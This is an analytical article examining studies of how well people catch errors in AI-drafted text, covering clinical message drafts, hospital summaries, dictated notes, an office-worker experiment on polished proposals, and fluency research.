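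Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became complacent because most of the drafts were fine. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality defines automation complacency as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. The explanation is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it, because all the physicians saw the same mixture of good and bad drafts. The drafter also wasn't very reliable, since four of the 18 drafts were faulty. If physicians still became complacent within 18 messages, their vigilance could drop considerably more with a drafter that is right 98% of the time.

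The ketoacidosis reply also fits what AHRQ calls functional fixedness, in which a plausible first answer makes people less likely to think of others. Stomach bugs are common in children, and the draft already gave that diagnosis when the physician began to consider the symptoms. Someone writing the reply from scratch would at least have had to choose a diagnosis.

That problem applies to ordinary email more readily than the miss rate does. Helen knows her own calendar and tenants, so she may well spot a wrong date more often than a physician spots outdated guidance. But a draft that answers Martin's request about the boiler looks complete, just as the stomach-bug reply did, so she has the same reason to stop thinking about what else he wrote.

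## Drafts in real medical use: which errors get through

Physicians in the simulation had to deal with every draft, but in a working clinic they can ignore a draft and write the reply themselves, and they usually do. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 AI drafts from Stanford Health Care's messaging system, from October 2024 to January 2025. Clinicians had used only 132, or 8%. The used drafts contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft), while the 1,438 unused drafts contained 989 (0.69 per draft).

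Chen and colleagues counted the errors in the drafts as the AI wrote them, before any clinician edited them. The 36 errors were in drafts that someone had decided to use, and that person may then have corrected any number of them, from none to all. The figures therefore can't show that clinicians caught 60% of the errors.

The Stanford records also contain the replies that clinicians sent. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 36 errors survived in the 132 replies based on drafts, but running the same check on those replies would give a miss rate from ordinary work.

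### A language model labelled the errors

Having people read all 1,570 drafts closely would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a language model. They first listed 59 kinds of error, starting with physicians' suggestions and adding to them with the help of another 1,000 messages. The model then read each patient's message, the draft and some details from the patient's record, decided whether the draft contained an error, and chose labels from the list. The researchers also gave it up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies, so that it could judge the draft against local practice.

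To check the model's labels, a physician independently reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, compared with the model's 36. The two agreed on 59 labels, which made up 44% of the model's 134 and 58% of the physician's 102. The model over-flagged problems with style and clarity (32 drafts, compared with the physician's 16) and under-flagged problems with clinical reasoning (36 drafts, compared with 54).

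The counts of 36 and 989 are therefore rough. If the model mislabels used and unused drafts equally often, its mistakes would tend to shrink the difference between the two groups, so the overall gap is probably real. The figures for each kind of error are less reliable, because the model often chose the wrong label even when it correctly detected an error.

The errors also came in clusters. The model found all 1,025 in 307 drafts, an average of 3.3 per faulty draft. If the used drafts followed the same pattern, their 36 errors came from about 11 drafts. That would make 8% of the used drafts faulty, compared with 21% of the unused ones, and that difference is still too large to attribute to chance.

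### Choosing a draft without checking it

Chen and colleagues expected clinicians to use the better drafts, and they treat the lower error rate as a sign that their labelling works. But clinicians could produce that result without looking for errors.

Only 307 drafts had a flagged error, so at least 1,131 of the 1,438 unused drafts (79%) had none. Clinicians must have passed over most of these for other reasons. Perhaps the draft was too long, or the answer was just "yes, that's fine" and was quicker to type from scratch.

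If clinicians had picked 132 drafts at random, those drafts would have contained about 86 errors. The drafts they actually picked contained 36, about 50 fewer. They surely noticed some of the errors they avoided, since a draft that greets the wrong patient is hard to overlook. But they would also have avoided some without noticing. A simple question about a refill is easy for the AI to answer correctly, and a ready-made reply is also convenient for that kind of message. A clinician who used drafts only for simple questions would therefore end up with fewer errors even if they never read a draft critically. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare used and unused drafts for messages of similar difficulty.

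Choosing among drafts lowers the share of faulty drafts that enter review, but not the share of errors that reviewers then miss. It also protects less when people reject few drafts, because someone who uses nearly every draft faces nearly all the errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies of live use in which clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In the Bayreuth email experiment, by contrast, people accepted the first full draft 72% of the time.

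### Wrong names and missed emergencies

Chen and colleagues also compared how often each kind of error occurred in used and unused drafts. The last column of this table gives the difference as a number of drafts, assuming that the published percentages are shares of drafts.

| Error in the draft | Used compared with unused, percentage points | Equivalent among 132 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's question not fully answered | −8.0 | about 11 fewer |
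| Lack of empathy | −4.0 | about 5 fewer |
| Another patient's data | −2.4 | about 3 fewer |
| Wrong name in the greeting | −2.3 | about 3 fewer |
| Failure to direct the patient to more urgent care | +1.1 | 1.5 more |
| Departure from clinical guidelines | +0.9 | 1.2 more |
| No advice on what to do if things get worse | +0.4 | 0.5 more |
| Other possible diagnoses left out | +0.3 | 0.4 more |

This pattern is to be expected, because a clinician can see a wrong name in the first line but has to think about the patient's symptoms to realise that the draft should have included advice to go to hospital. The researchers had predicted that obvious flaws would put clinicians off and subtle ones would go unnoticed, and they consider the prediction confirmed.

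The increases are far too small to confirm it. A gap of 1.1 percentage points could mean that as few as 2 of the 132 used drafts and 6 of the 1,438 unused ones contained the error. If those eight drafts were distributed at random, two or more would be in the used group about 14% of the time. With 59 kinds of error to compare, several would be more common in used drafts by chance. The published percentages might also be shares of errors rather than of drafts, in which case each increase amounts to less than half of one error.

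The study included too few subtle clinical errors to show whether clinicians prefer or avoid drafts that contain them.

The evidence for the decreases also varies in strength. Even if none of the 132 used drafts had the wrong name, chance would produce a result like that about 5% of the time. The evidence for the drop in unanswered questions is much stronger. That drop is a little surprising, because unanswered questions are omissions, which are supposed to be hard to notice.

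Clinicians probably notice an unanswered question more easily because they have just read it in the patient's message. Patients rarely ask whether their problem is an emergency, so there is often nothing in the message to remind the clinician that the draft should tell them. Likewise, Helen would be more likely to notice that her draft ignores Martin's question than that it fails to warn him about the water being off, which he never asked about.

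### How much of a draft survives editing

Clinicians do edit the drafts they choose to use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all drafts in pilots at working clinics needed edits before sending. In one study that Hu and colleagues cover, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with few or no changes. In the simulation, by contrast, more than a third of the physicians sent each faulty draft untouched.

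*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study of live use, includes examples of what physicians changed. One 103-word draft to a patient with knee and elbow pain said that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary and that they could discuss it at the next appointment. The physician's reply was 59 words. In another case, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second.

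An older study suggests that physicians cut much less when they have to work from the draft. For *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question. Six radiation oncologists answered the questions themselves, then edited GPT-4's replies without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, while GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words before editing and 160 after.

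The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to what the oncologists wrote unaided. The oncologists kept much of the background information that GPT-4 had added, presumably because they thought patients would find it useful. That is reasonable, but each patient would then receive more than a hundred words that the oncologist would not have written and has to vouch for.

The physicians also judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). In most of these cases, the draft had misjudged how urgent the problem was. These figures include only the dangers the physicians noticed, so they could be too low.

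The average lengths, like edit distances, can't show whether the oncologists corrected the dangerous drafts. The drafts also came from a model that is several generations old, so the 7.1% figure is weak evidence about current systems. The finding about length is more likely to still hold, because it concerns what people do with acceptable text they didn't ask for.

### What drafts would need to match the clinician's own reply

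In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI drafts matched clinicians' replies to patients. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large American hospital system, used most of them to train models, and kept some for the test.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the university's news release about the work, describes a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies. In fact the hospital system doesn't allow the researchers' models to be used on live messages, and no clinician in the study edited a draft. The amount of editing is an estimate by another language model. It takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Content that appears in both would stay, content found only in the reply would have to be added, and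 content found only in the draft would have to go. This gives two proportions:

- P, precision: the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply
- R, recall: the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers.

The score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model Seegmiller and colleagues tried, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and a score of 0.26 when they told it what kinds of content clinicians' replies contain. They interpret this score as a 26% reduction in editing, compared with writing the whole reply. One of their own models reached 25%.

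When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it saved only 24%, about as much as the AI draft did. Most of the estimated editing therefore reflects competent people choosing to say different things, so the 74% that remains is not an error rate.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that if he had to edit 75% of a message, it might be quicker to write it himself. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when clinicians edit less than 30%. By that standard, the best drafts would hardly be worth having if clinicians turned them into exactly what they would have written, as the estimate assumes. The Boston oncologists did not do this. They cut nine words from the average draft, but would have had to cut 135 to match the length of their own replies.

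This can let errors through because a clinician who starts with an acceptable 169-word draft can skip deciding what the patient needs to hear, as with the stomach-bug reply in the simulation. In another example, from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

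The AI drafts generally failed to ask questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. The clinicians' figures are somewhat inflated, because in two of the three test sets the researchers had paid them to write ideal replies and given them a list of things to consider, including questions. The gap is still large, and it makes reviewing harder because a draft that gives an answer looks more finished than one that asks a question, even when asking is the right thing to do.

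### Hospital summaries edited in three minutes

An edited reply can stay close to its draft either because the draft is good or because the editor is careless. A study at NYU Langone Health in New York shows how hard it is to tell which. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) collected the summaries that physicians had written at the time for 100 patients with hospital stays of four to eight days. They then used an AI tool to write another summary of each stay from the patient's notes.

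Ten residents (physicians in training) then edited both versions. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary to be complete, concise, easy to follow and free of false statements. The researchers didn't tell them which summary the AI had written. Finally, eight senior physicians compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing where each came from. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 ratings.

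The residents changed 31.5% of the AI summaries and 44.8% of the physicians' summaries. After these edits, the senior physicians judged the physicians' version more accurate in 52 of the 200 ratings and the AI version more accurate in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. They called the physicians' version only slightly better in 43 of the 52 ratings that favoured it.

The text that residents edited less had more inaccuracies in the end. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* presents this as a sign that polished AI text leads people to overlook mistakes, and Small, the paper's lead author, makes a similar point there. The paper is more cautious and also mentions the software, the instructions given to the AI and the study design as possible causes.

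The caution is right, because nobody counted the inaccuracies before the residents started correcting the summaries. Suppose each AI summary began with four false statements and each physician's summary with two, and residents corrected half of them in both. Each AI summary would still have two and each physician's summary one, although the residents had been equally careful with both. There was good reason to expect more errors in the AI summaries at the start, because the models of the time couldn't read a whole hospital record at once. The tool therefore summarised the notes, then summarised the summaries, and often got the order of events wrong.

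The residents' lighter editing of the AI summaries isn't good evidence of carelessness either. They removed about as much from the AI summaries as from the physicians' (396 characters compared with 422), but added clearly less (197 compared with 359). They apparently found less missing from the AI versions, which the senior physicians also rated as clearly more complete.

Drafts in the Bayreuth email experiment tended to leave facts out, but the AI had no access to the briefing, whereas the NYU tool had the patient's notes. An email assistant with access to Helen's calendar and past messages would be closer to the NYU tool. It could get more details wrong, and she would have more statements to check.

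Three minutes was also very short for checking a 280-word summary of a week in hospital, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may have let more errors through than usual. They have since worked with the software's maker to link each fact in a summary to the note it came from.

### Who removed the errors from dictated notes

The most impressive figure in favour of review comes from notes that physicians dictated and speech-recognition software typed. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, states that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. On its face, this suggests that reviewers catch most clinically significant errors.

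The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). They are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly affect the patient's care or cause trouble with billing or in court. The study examined 217 notes dictated in 2016 at two American hospital organisations. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text, and the physician who had dictated the note then read and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

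| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Review cleared 121 notes of significant errors. The transcriptionists cleared 106 of them and removed 91% of the errors. The physicians cleared the other 15, which were 47% of the 32 faulty notes that reached them. With so few notes, the plausible range for the physicians is roughly 31% to 64%. These are net figures, since a reviewer can also introduce an error.

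That is better than the one-third detection rate in the simulation, but both figures are uncertain enough that the true rates could be the same. The physicians had a harder task because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors. But they also had the advantage of reading their own words, so they could notice a mistake by remembering what they had said, although half of them signed more than 23 hours after the text came back.

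The transcriptionists had advantages that few email users have. Correcting the text was their whole job, and they could check it against the recording. Many of the software's errors were also more obvious than a language model's usually are. For example, the software wrote "cereal" for "serial", and "neck veins are evaluated" where the physician had said "follow up in 3 to 5 days".

O'Kane and colleagues mainly review newer software that listens to a consultation and writes the note. They report invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in such notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the invented sentences, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also cite a steep fall in errors after human review, but it was measured on a different kind of mistake and mostly reflects the work of people who are not involved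 when the newer software is used.

Some of the physicians missed even obvious faults. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes with these marks still in them, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

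## 903 office workers review a polished and an unpolished draft

A blank between question marks shows that something is missing. AI drafts rarely contain such signs, and people often use AI to remove them by pasting in rough notes and asking for a professional version. Atlassian, an Australian company that sells software for office teams, suspected that typos and abbreviations prompt readers to check a text more carefully, so removing them would make serious flaws harder to spot. In 2026 its research group tested this on 903 full-time office workers.

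### One proposal in three versions

The participants reviewed a colleague's proposal to build a website where employees could solve their own IT problems, so that they would send fewer requests ("tickets") to IT support. The researchers had planted two flaws. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the website, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of tickets.

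A reviewer can find both the missing adoption plan and the wrong success measure without looking anything up. To find the wrong measure, the reviewer has to compare it with the proposal's aim and realise that a site could get plenty of visits while the tickets keep coming. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people catch errors like Helen's wrong date.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions: the rough draft, an AI-polished draft, or the polished draft with the line "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Atlassian describes AI polish as fixing grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. Participants then answered questions about the proposal and the colleague who sent it.

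| Measure | Polished draft compared with rough draft | Polished draft with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging the missing adoption plan | 22% less likely | no figure published |
| Flagging the wrong success measure | 15% less likely | no figure published |
| Willingness to give feedback | 18% lower | back to the level for the rough draft |
| Time spent reviewing | 62% more | no figure published |
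| Reading speed | 31% slower | no figure published |
| Rating the draft as highly final | 2.5 times as likely (37%) | 21% |
| Agreeing that the author put in high effort | 1.7 times as likely (64%) | 69% |

The ratios suggest that about 15% of reviewers rated the rough draft as highly final and about 38% thought its author had worked hard on it.

### What the relative figures leave open

Atlassian doesn't publish the share of reviewers who found either flaw in any version, so the 22% drop could reflect a large or small increase in misses. If 80% of reviewers found the missing adoption plan in the rough draft, about 62% found it in the polished one, and misses nearly doubled, from 20% to 38%. If only 10% found it in the rough draft, about 8% found it in the polished one, and misses barely changed, from 90% to 92%.

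The sample size narrows this down a little. Atlassian says polish made reviewers "significantly less likely to spot flaws". If the difference was statistically significant for each flaw, and each group had about 300 people, then at least a third of reviewers must have found the missing adoption plan in the rough draft, and at least about half must have found the wrong success measure. With lower rates, the differences would have been too small to reach significance. At those minimum rates, polish adds seven or eight misses per hundred reviewers for each flaw. But Atlassian may have meant "significantly" in its everyday sense, in which case the effect could be smaller.

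A language model coded the participants' written answers, which is a reasonable way to get through 903 sets of comments but could affect the result. Someone reviewing an unpolished draft might write "no adoption plan", while someone reviewing a polished one might suggest "thinking a bit more about how staff will hear about this". If the model counted only the blunt comment as catching the problem, polish would look more harmful than it is. Atlassian doesn't report checking the coding against a human reader's, and at Stanford a model and a physician often disagreed about which errors a drafted reply contained.

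The company also ran the study and published it as a short summary without raw counts or margins of error. Because it sells AI writing tools, it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm from polish. It may have had more reason to favor the remedy, which is simple and lets people keep polishing their drafts.

All participants read the same proposal, so we can't tell how much the effect would vary with other documents, other flaws or a lighter polish.

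### Reviewers may have noticed flaws and kept quiet

A participant could notice that website visits are a poor measure of success and decide not to mention it. Most of those who saw the polished draft thought its author had worked hard, which makes criticism feel less kind, and their willingness to give feedback fell by about as much as their flagging of flaws. In signal detection terms, polish may have raised reviewers' criterion for flagging a flaw without changing their sensitivity to flaws. Distinguishing a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity would require a false-alarm rate, which Atlassian doesn't report.

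This matters for email because Helen has no colleague to offend when she corrects her assistant's draft. If tact caused most of the drop, she has little to worry about, but if reviewers overlooked the flaws because the draft seemed finished, she has the same problem, since her assistant's drafts also look finished.

The label offers some evidence that looking finished affects how people review a draft. Although the proposal's wording was unchanged, far fewer reviewers rated the labelled draft as highly final, and their willingness to give feedback recovered. They thought no less of the author's effort, so tact alone can't easily explain the original reluctance. Atlassian says the label "almost entirely negates the AI polish effect", but without a figure for how many flaws the labelled group found, it is hard to know whether the label also helped reviewers find them.

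The label also came with a request for feedback. People who are asked for criticism will probably give more of it whether or not the document says "Early Draft". The researchers would have needed one group that saw only the label and another that saw only the request to separate the two effects. In draft review, the label would also appear on every email the assistant writes, so Helen would probably stop noticing it within a week.

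### Were older workers and managers immune?

Atlassian reports that flaw detection fell steeply among participants under 30 and among entry-level employees. It did not change meaningfully among those aged 46 or over, or among managers. The company concludes that experience protects people from the effect.

That could be right, since someone who has watched a few internal websites go unused will ask about adoption however well the proposal reads. But the company gives no figures for these groups, and small groups often show no clear change even when there is one. If each age group made up a third of the sample, about 100 people aged 46 or over saw each version. Suppose 50% of them found a flaw in the rough draft and 39% found it in the polished one, the same 22% relative drop as in the whole sample. That difference would be statistically significant in only about one in three such experiments.

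Managers are likely to be older than entry-level staff, so the results by age and by seniority may partly reflect the same effect. The practising physicians in the simulation missed two thirds of the faulty drafts despite their experience, although nobody tested them on unpolished versions.

### Why people might read fluent text less critically

Psychologists have an older explanation for why a well-presented text might escape criticism. It concerns fluency, which is how easily a text reads, whether or not it is true. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, set out the steps:

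1. People know that familiar material is easier to read than new material, so when a text reads easily, they take it to be familiar, even if the ease only comes from a clear typeface.
2. A statement that feels familiar seems more likely to be true, partly because people assume that they have heard it before and that others believe it too.
3. People examine a statement less closely once it seems true, and are more confident in the first thought it brings to mind.

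In one supporting experiment that Song and Schwarz cite, people were more likely to believe a statement about a city in Chile when the colour contrast made it easy to read. In another, people were more likely to accept that "woes unite foes" than that "woes unite enemies".

The best-known example of readers missing an error despite knowing the facts is the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson demonstrated in 1981. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants gave the expected wrong answer to 52.3% of such questions, even though the researchers had told them that some questions might be faulty. When participants judged statements as true or false and the wrong name came first, the figure fell to 26.5%.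 The illusion disappeared when Moses was replaced with Nixon.

The usual explanation is that people compare a sentence roughly with what they know, and look closely only if it doesn't seem to match. Moses is close enough to Noah to pass, since both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God. "Wednesday 14 October" is similarly close to "Thursday 15 October", but Helen would notice if her draft put the boiler inspection on Christmas Day.

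Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and always offered "can't say" as an answer. The students chose it for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones. Using those averages as the hit rate and false-alarm rate gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.98 and a criterion (c) of about 0.76, so the students were strongly inclined to accept questions as sound. Some of them also lacked the knowledge they needed. Other students tested on the underlying facts got about 70% right.

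In later experiments, participants could win or lose money depending on their answers, but this reduced the illusion only slightly. So even if people take more care over real emails than they did in the Bayreuth experiment, they may catch only slightly more of the errors that resemble the truth.

### Does hard-to-read type help?

If people are less alert to errors in text that is easy to read, making the text harder to read should help them catch more. Song and Schwarz gave 32 students the Moses question and a question with no error in it, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. Some students saw both questions in black Arial, and the others saw them in a grey script typeface that was harder to read.

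In the easy typeface, 15 of 17 students fell for the Moses question, compared with 8 of 15 in the hard one. But the hard typeface also made students worse at the question that contained no error. Only 8 of 15 correctly answered "Switzerland", compared with 15 of 17 in the easy typeface. The students apparently became more doubtful of their first thought, whether it was right or wrong. A reviewer in that frame of mind might correct more wrong dates but also change some right ones.

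In a further experiment, 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua in the Bible (it was Jonah who was swallowed). The hard typeface cut the share who answered "whale" or "fish" from 47% to 23%. The share who recognised the question as faulty rose from 23% to 40%, but the increase was not significant.

The effect has not held up well since. Janoušková, Kocyan and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of font readability on the Moses illusion*, repeated the test with 87 students. With the hard typeface, 43% noticed the error, compared with 37% with the easy one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −15 to +27 percentage points. This interval excludes the 34-point gap in the original Moses experiment but includes the 17-point gap in the Joshua one, so a large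 effect is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

A related claim, that hard-to-read type makes people reason better about logic problems, has less support. An earlier experiment found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that a large international project repeated the test in 2018 and found an effect of −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.01. Hard-to-read type may also reduce readers' motivation. It did so in *Demotivated, but still attentive*, a 2025 experiment with a 2,780-word German scientific article, but made no difference to comprehension.

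Displaying email drafts in an ugly typeface is therefore unlikely to be worth the annoyance. These failures also weaken the claim that ease of reading controls how critically people read. Speckmann and Unkelbach did find the Moses illusion itself in all four of their experiments, so the failures don't count against it.

### The polished draft took longer to read

Reviewers in the Atlassian experiment read the polished proposal 31% more slowly than the unpolished one and spent 62% more time on it. This result fits the fluency account badly, because if polish hid the flaws by making the proposal easier to read, reviewers should have read it faster. Haste can't explain the missed flaws either.

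The polished draft was probably longer. A 31% drop in reading speed means about 45% more time per word, so the text would have to be about 12% longer to account for the full 62% increase in time. This is only a guess, because the researchers also measured writing time, and the 62% may include some of it.

At least two explanations could account for people spending more time and finding less. They may have put their effort into working out what the business language meant, leaving less for judging whether the plan made sense. Or they may have taken the draft for a finished document, and so checked that they understood it instead of looking for what was missing. The label's effect favours the second explanation, since the label didn't make the words any easier to read. But the label came with a request for feedback, so this conclusion isn't firm.

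A weaker version of the fluency account could still be true. Text can feel smooth even when its length and formality make it slow to read, and perhaps that smoothness makes people less careful. But the account then no longer predicts reading time, so it is harder to test. On the present evidence, looking finished explains the results of this experiment better than ease of reading does.

### How much effort AI text takes to read

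*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that AI rewriting makes each word slightly harder to read. The researchers compared 496 news articles with rewrites by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, that kept the same facts. No person read the articles for the study; the researchers estimated reading times with another model, which they had trained on eye-tracking recordings to predict how long people look at each word.

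| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 511 words | 496 words |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |

The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which take more time to read. But each word was also easier to predict from the words before it, which saves time. The first effect was slightly larger, so the predicted reading time per word rose by about 1.6%. The total predicted reading time still fell by 1.2% because the rewrites were shorter.

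On texts with known reading times, the model's predictions of average time per word were off by 15 or 16 milliseconds, about four times the difference between the originals and the rewrites. Averaging over 496 pairs removes most of the random error but would not remove a consistent bias. The model could have such a bias on a language model's prose because it learned from people reading newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopaedia-style texts.

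Even if the predictions are exactly right, the extra time in a 100-word email is about a third of a second, too little to explain the slow reading in the Atlassian experiment. But Cekini and colleagues started from professional journalism, which left much less to change in polishing than Atlassian's rough draft did.

Experiments that record eye movements have found similar results. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which readers' eyes rested longer on AI-generated text than on human-written text, a difference that readability scores did not explain. The paper's own experiment tested disclosure labels by tracking the eyes of 30 people as they read news articles that ChatGPT had edited or partly written. Readers who saw a one-line notice about the use of AI spent 19% longer looking at the article and notice than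 readers who saw a detailed notice, although the detailed notice contained more text.

Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short notice makes readers wonder what the AI did but doesn't tell them. This makes it more believable that a brief "Early Draft" label could change how people read an otherwise identical proposal. But the articles contained no planted errors, so looking at them for longer may not have helped anyone find mistakes. The same caution applies to a firm that logs how long its staff keep drafts open, because the people who found fewer flaws in the Atlassian experiment kept the draft open longer.

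### People question finished-looking output less often

The impression that a draft is finished may also explain a pattern in how people ordinarily use AI. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses "fluency" to mean skill in working with AI, not ease of reading. Anthropic examined 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in January 2026. A version of Claude recorded whether the user in each conversation did certain things, such as checking a fact or stating a goal.

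In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations gave more direction. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, for example, and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they examined the result less:

- they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context
- they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts
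- they were 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

Across all the conversations, people who refined the output over several turns were much more likely to question it. The artifact conversations had more refinement than the others but less questioning, so their users seem to have been asking for changes more than checking claims.

Anthropic suggests that users may have treated work that looked finished as finished. Polished prose alone doesn't explain this well, because Claude's ordinary chat replies are also grammatical and well organised. Artifacts differ from those replies because they come complete and ready to use. An email draft with a greeting and a sign-off also comes that way, unlike a list of suggested points for a reply.

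However, the comparison is only a correlation, and the artifacts included code. People can check a program by running it or a letter by showing it to a colleague, and neither check would appear in the conversation. Someone designing a web page also has fewer facts to check than someone asking about tax. Anthropic acknowledges these limitations, which make the index weaker evidence than Atlassian's randomised experiment, even though it covers far more real work.

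### Checking one's own words after AI has polished them

The reviewers in the Atlassian experiment read a colleague's proposal, whereas people who use a polish button in an email program are usually reviewing the AI's version of their own message. For example, Helen types "boiler weds 14th 10am, shout if probs", the AI turns this into three courteous sentences, and she checks them.

The fluency account predicts that she will do this worse than a colleague would, because she already knows what the message is about. Song and Schwarz cite experiments in which people examined familiar persuasive messages less thoroughly than unfamiliar ones. But an author can remember what she meant to say, as the physicians who signed their own dictated notes could.

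Remembering the original helps an author catch an error only if the software changed the meaning. If Helen typed the wrong date herself, the polished version will match what she remembers typing, and she has even less reason to check her calendar. The flaws in the Atlassian proposal were likewise already in the rough draft. None of these experiments gave the same text to its author and to someone else, so they don't show whether authors are better or worse than other people at checking it.

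When the assistant writes the whole reply, Helen has no memory of choosing the words. She is more like someone reviewing a colleague's proposal than an author rereading her own work, except that the message will go out under her name.

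## 2,784 reviewers and the effect of early AI accuracy

Someone who reviews hundreds of drafts from the same AI assistant may well check less carefully if the early ones were accurate. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a short version of this with 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Seeing three correct figures at the start, rather than three wrong ones, made no meaningful difference to how many later errors people caught.

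### Ten tables of emissions figures

The participants were Americans who did the task online for £1.95. Each screen showed a table of a company's greenhouse gas emissions and a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scopes are accounting categories; Scope 1, for example, covers a company's own operations.) The participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect.

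The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, imitating errors that language models had made in the same kind of work. They compared the answers with correct values from experts.

Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the same three always came first. The suggestions for those three were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Of the other seven suggestions, four were wrong and three correct, and only these seven counted towards the results. The researchers also randomly varied whether people who marked a figure as incorrect had to type the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would get a bonus of £0.75.

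| What the researchers varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| First three suggestions all correct or all wrong | No meaningful difference in misses, false alarms or accuracy |
| Having to type the correct figure | More misses, fewer false alarms, and accuracy of 68% compared with 66% |
| Bonus for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful difference |

The bonus was a weak test of whether money helps, because someone with a one in ten chance of winning it would gain 7.5p on average.

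### Three good suggestions may be too few

The result for early accuracy held when the researchers excluded people who gave the same answer for all ten tables, and when they adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) also state it in the abstract of the *Harvard Data Science Review* version. The experiment was large enough for a two-point difference in accuracy to be statistically significant, so the researchers would almost certainly have seen an effect if three good suggestions had lowered detection by five points or more.

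But three suggestions give people far less experience with an assistant than a year of use would, and four of the next seven suggestions were wrong, which would have undone any trust the first three built. People may have been careless on the fourth table and careful again by the sixth. The researchers couldn't check, because their software didn't record the order in which each person saw the last seven tables.

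The paper describes no feedback, so participants also had to judge for themselves whether the early suggestions were right. Someone who missed all three early errors would have thought the AI had made no mistakes so far. In the advice experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned which assistant to believe only if they saw the correct answers afterwards.

Beck and colleagues offer two explanations. People may arrive with a belief about AI that a few examples can't change, or they may check each suggestion afresh. First impressions can matter in other tasks, though. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

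### Having to type the correct figure

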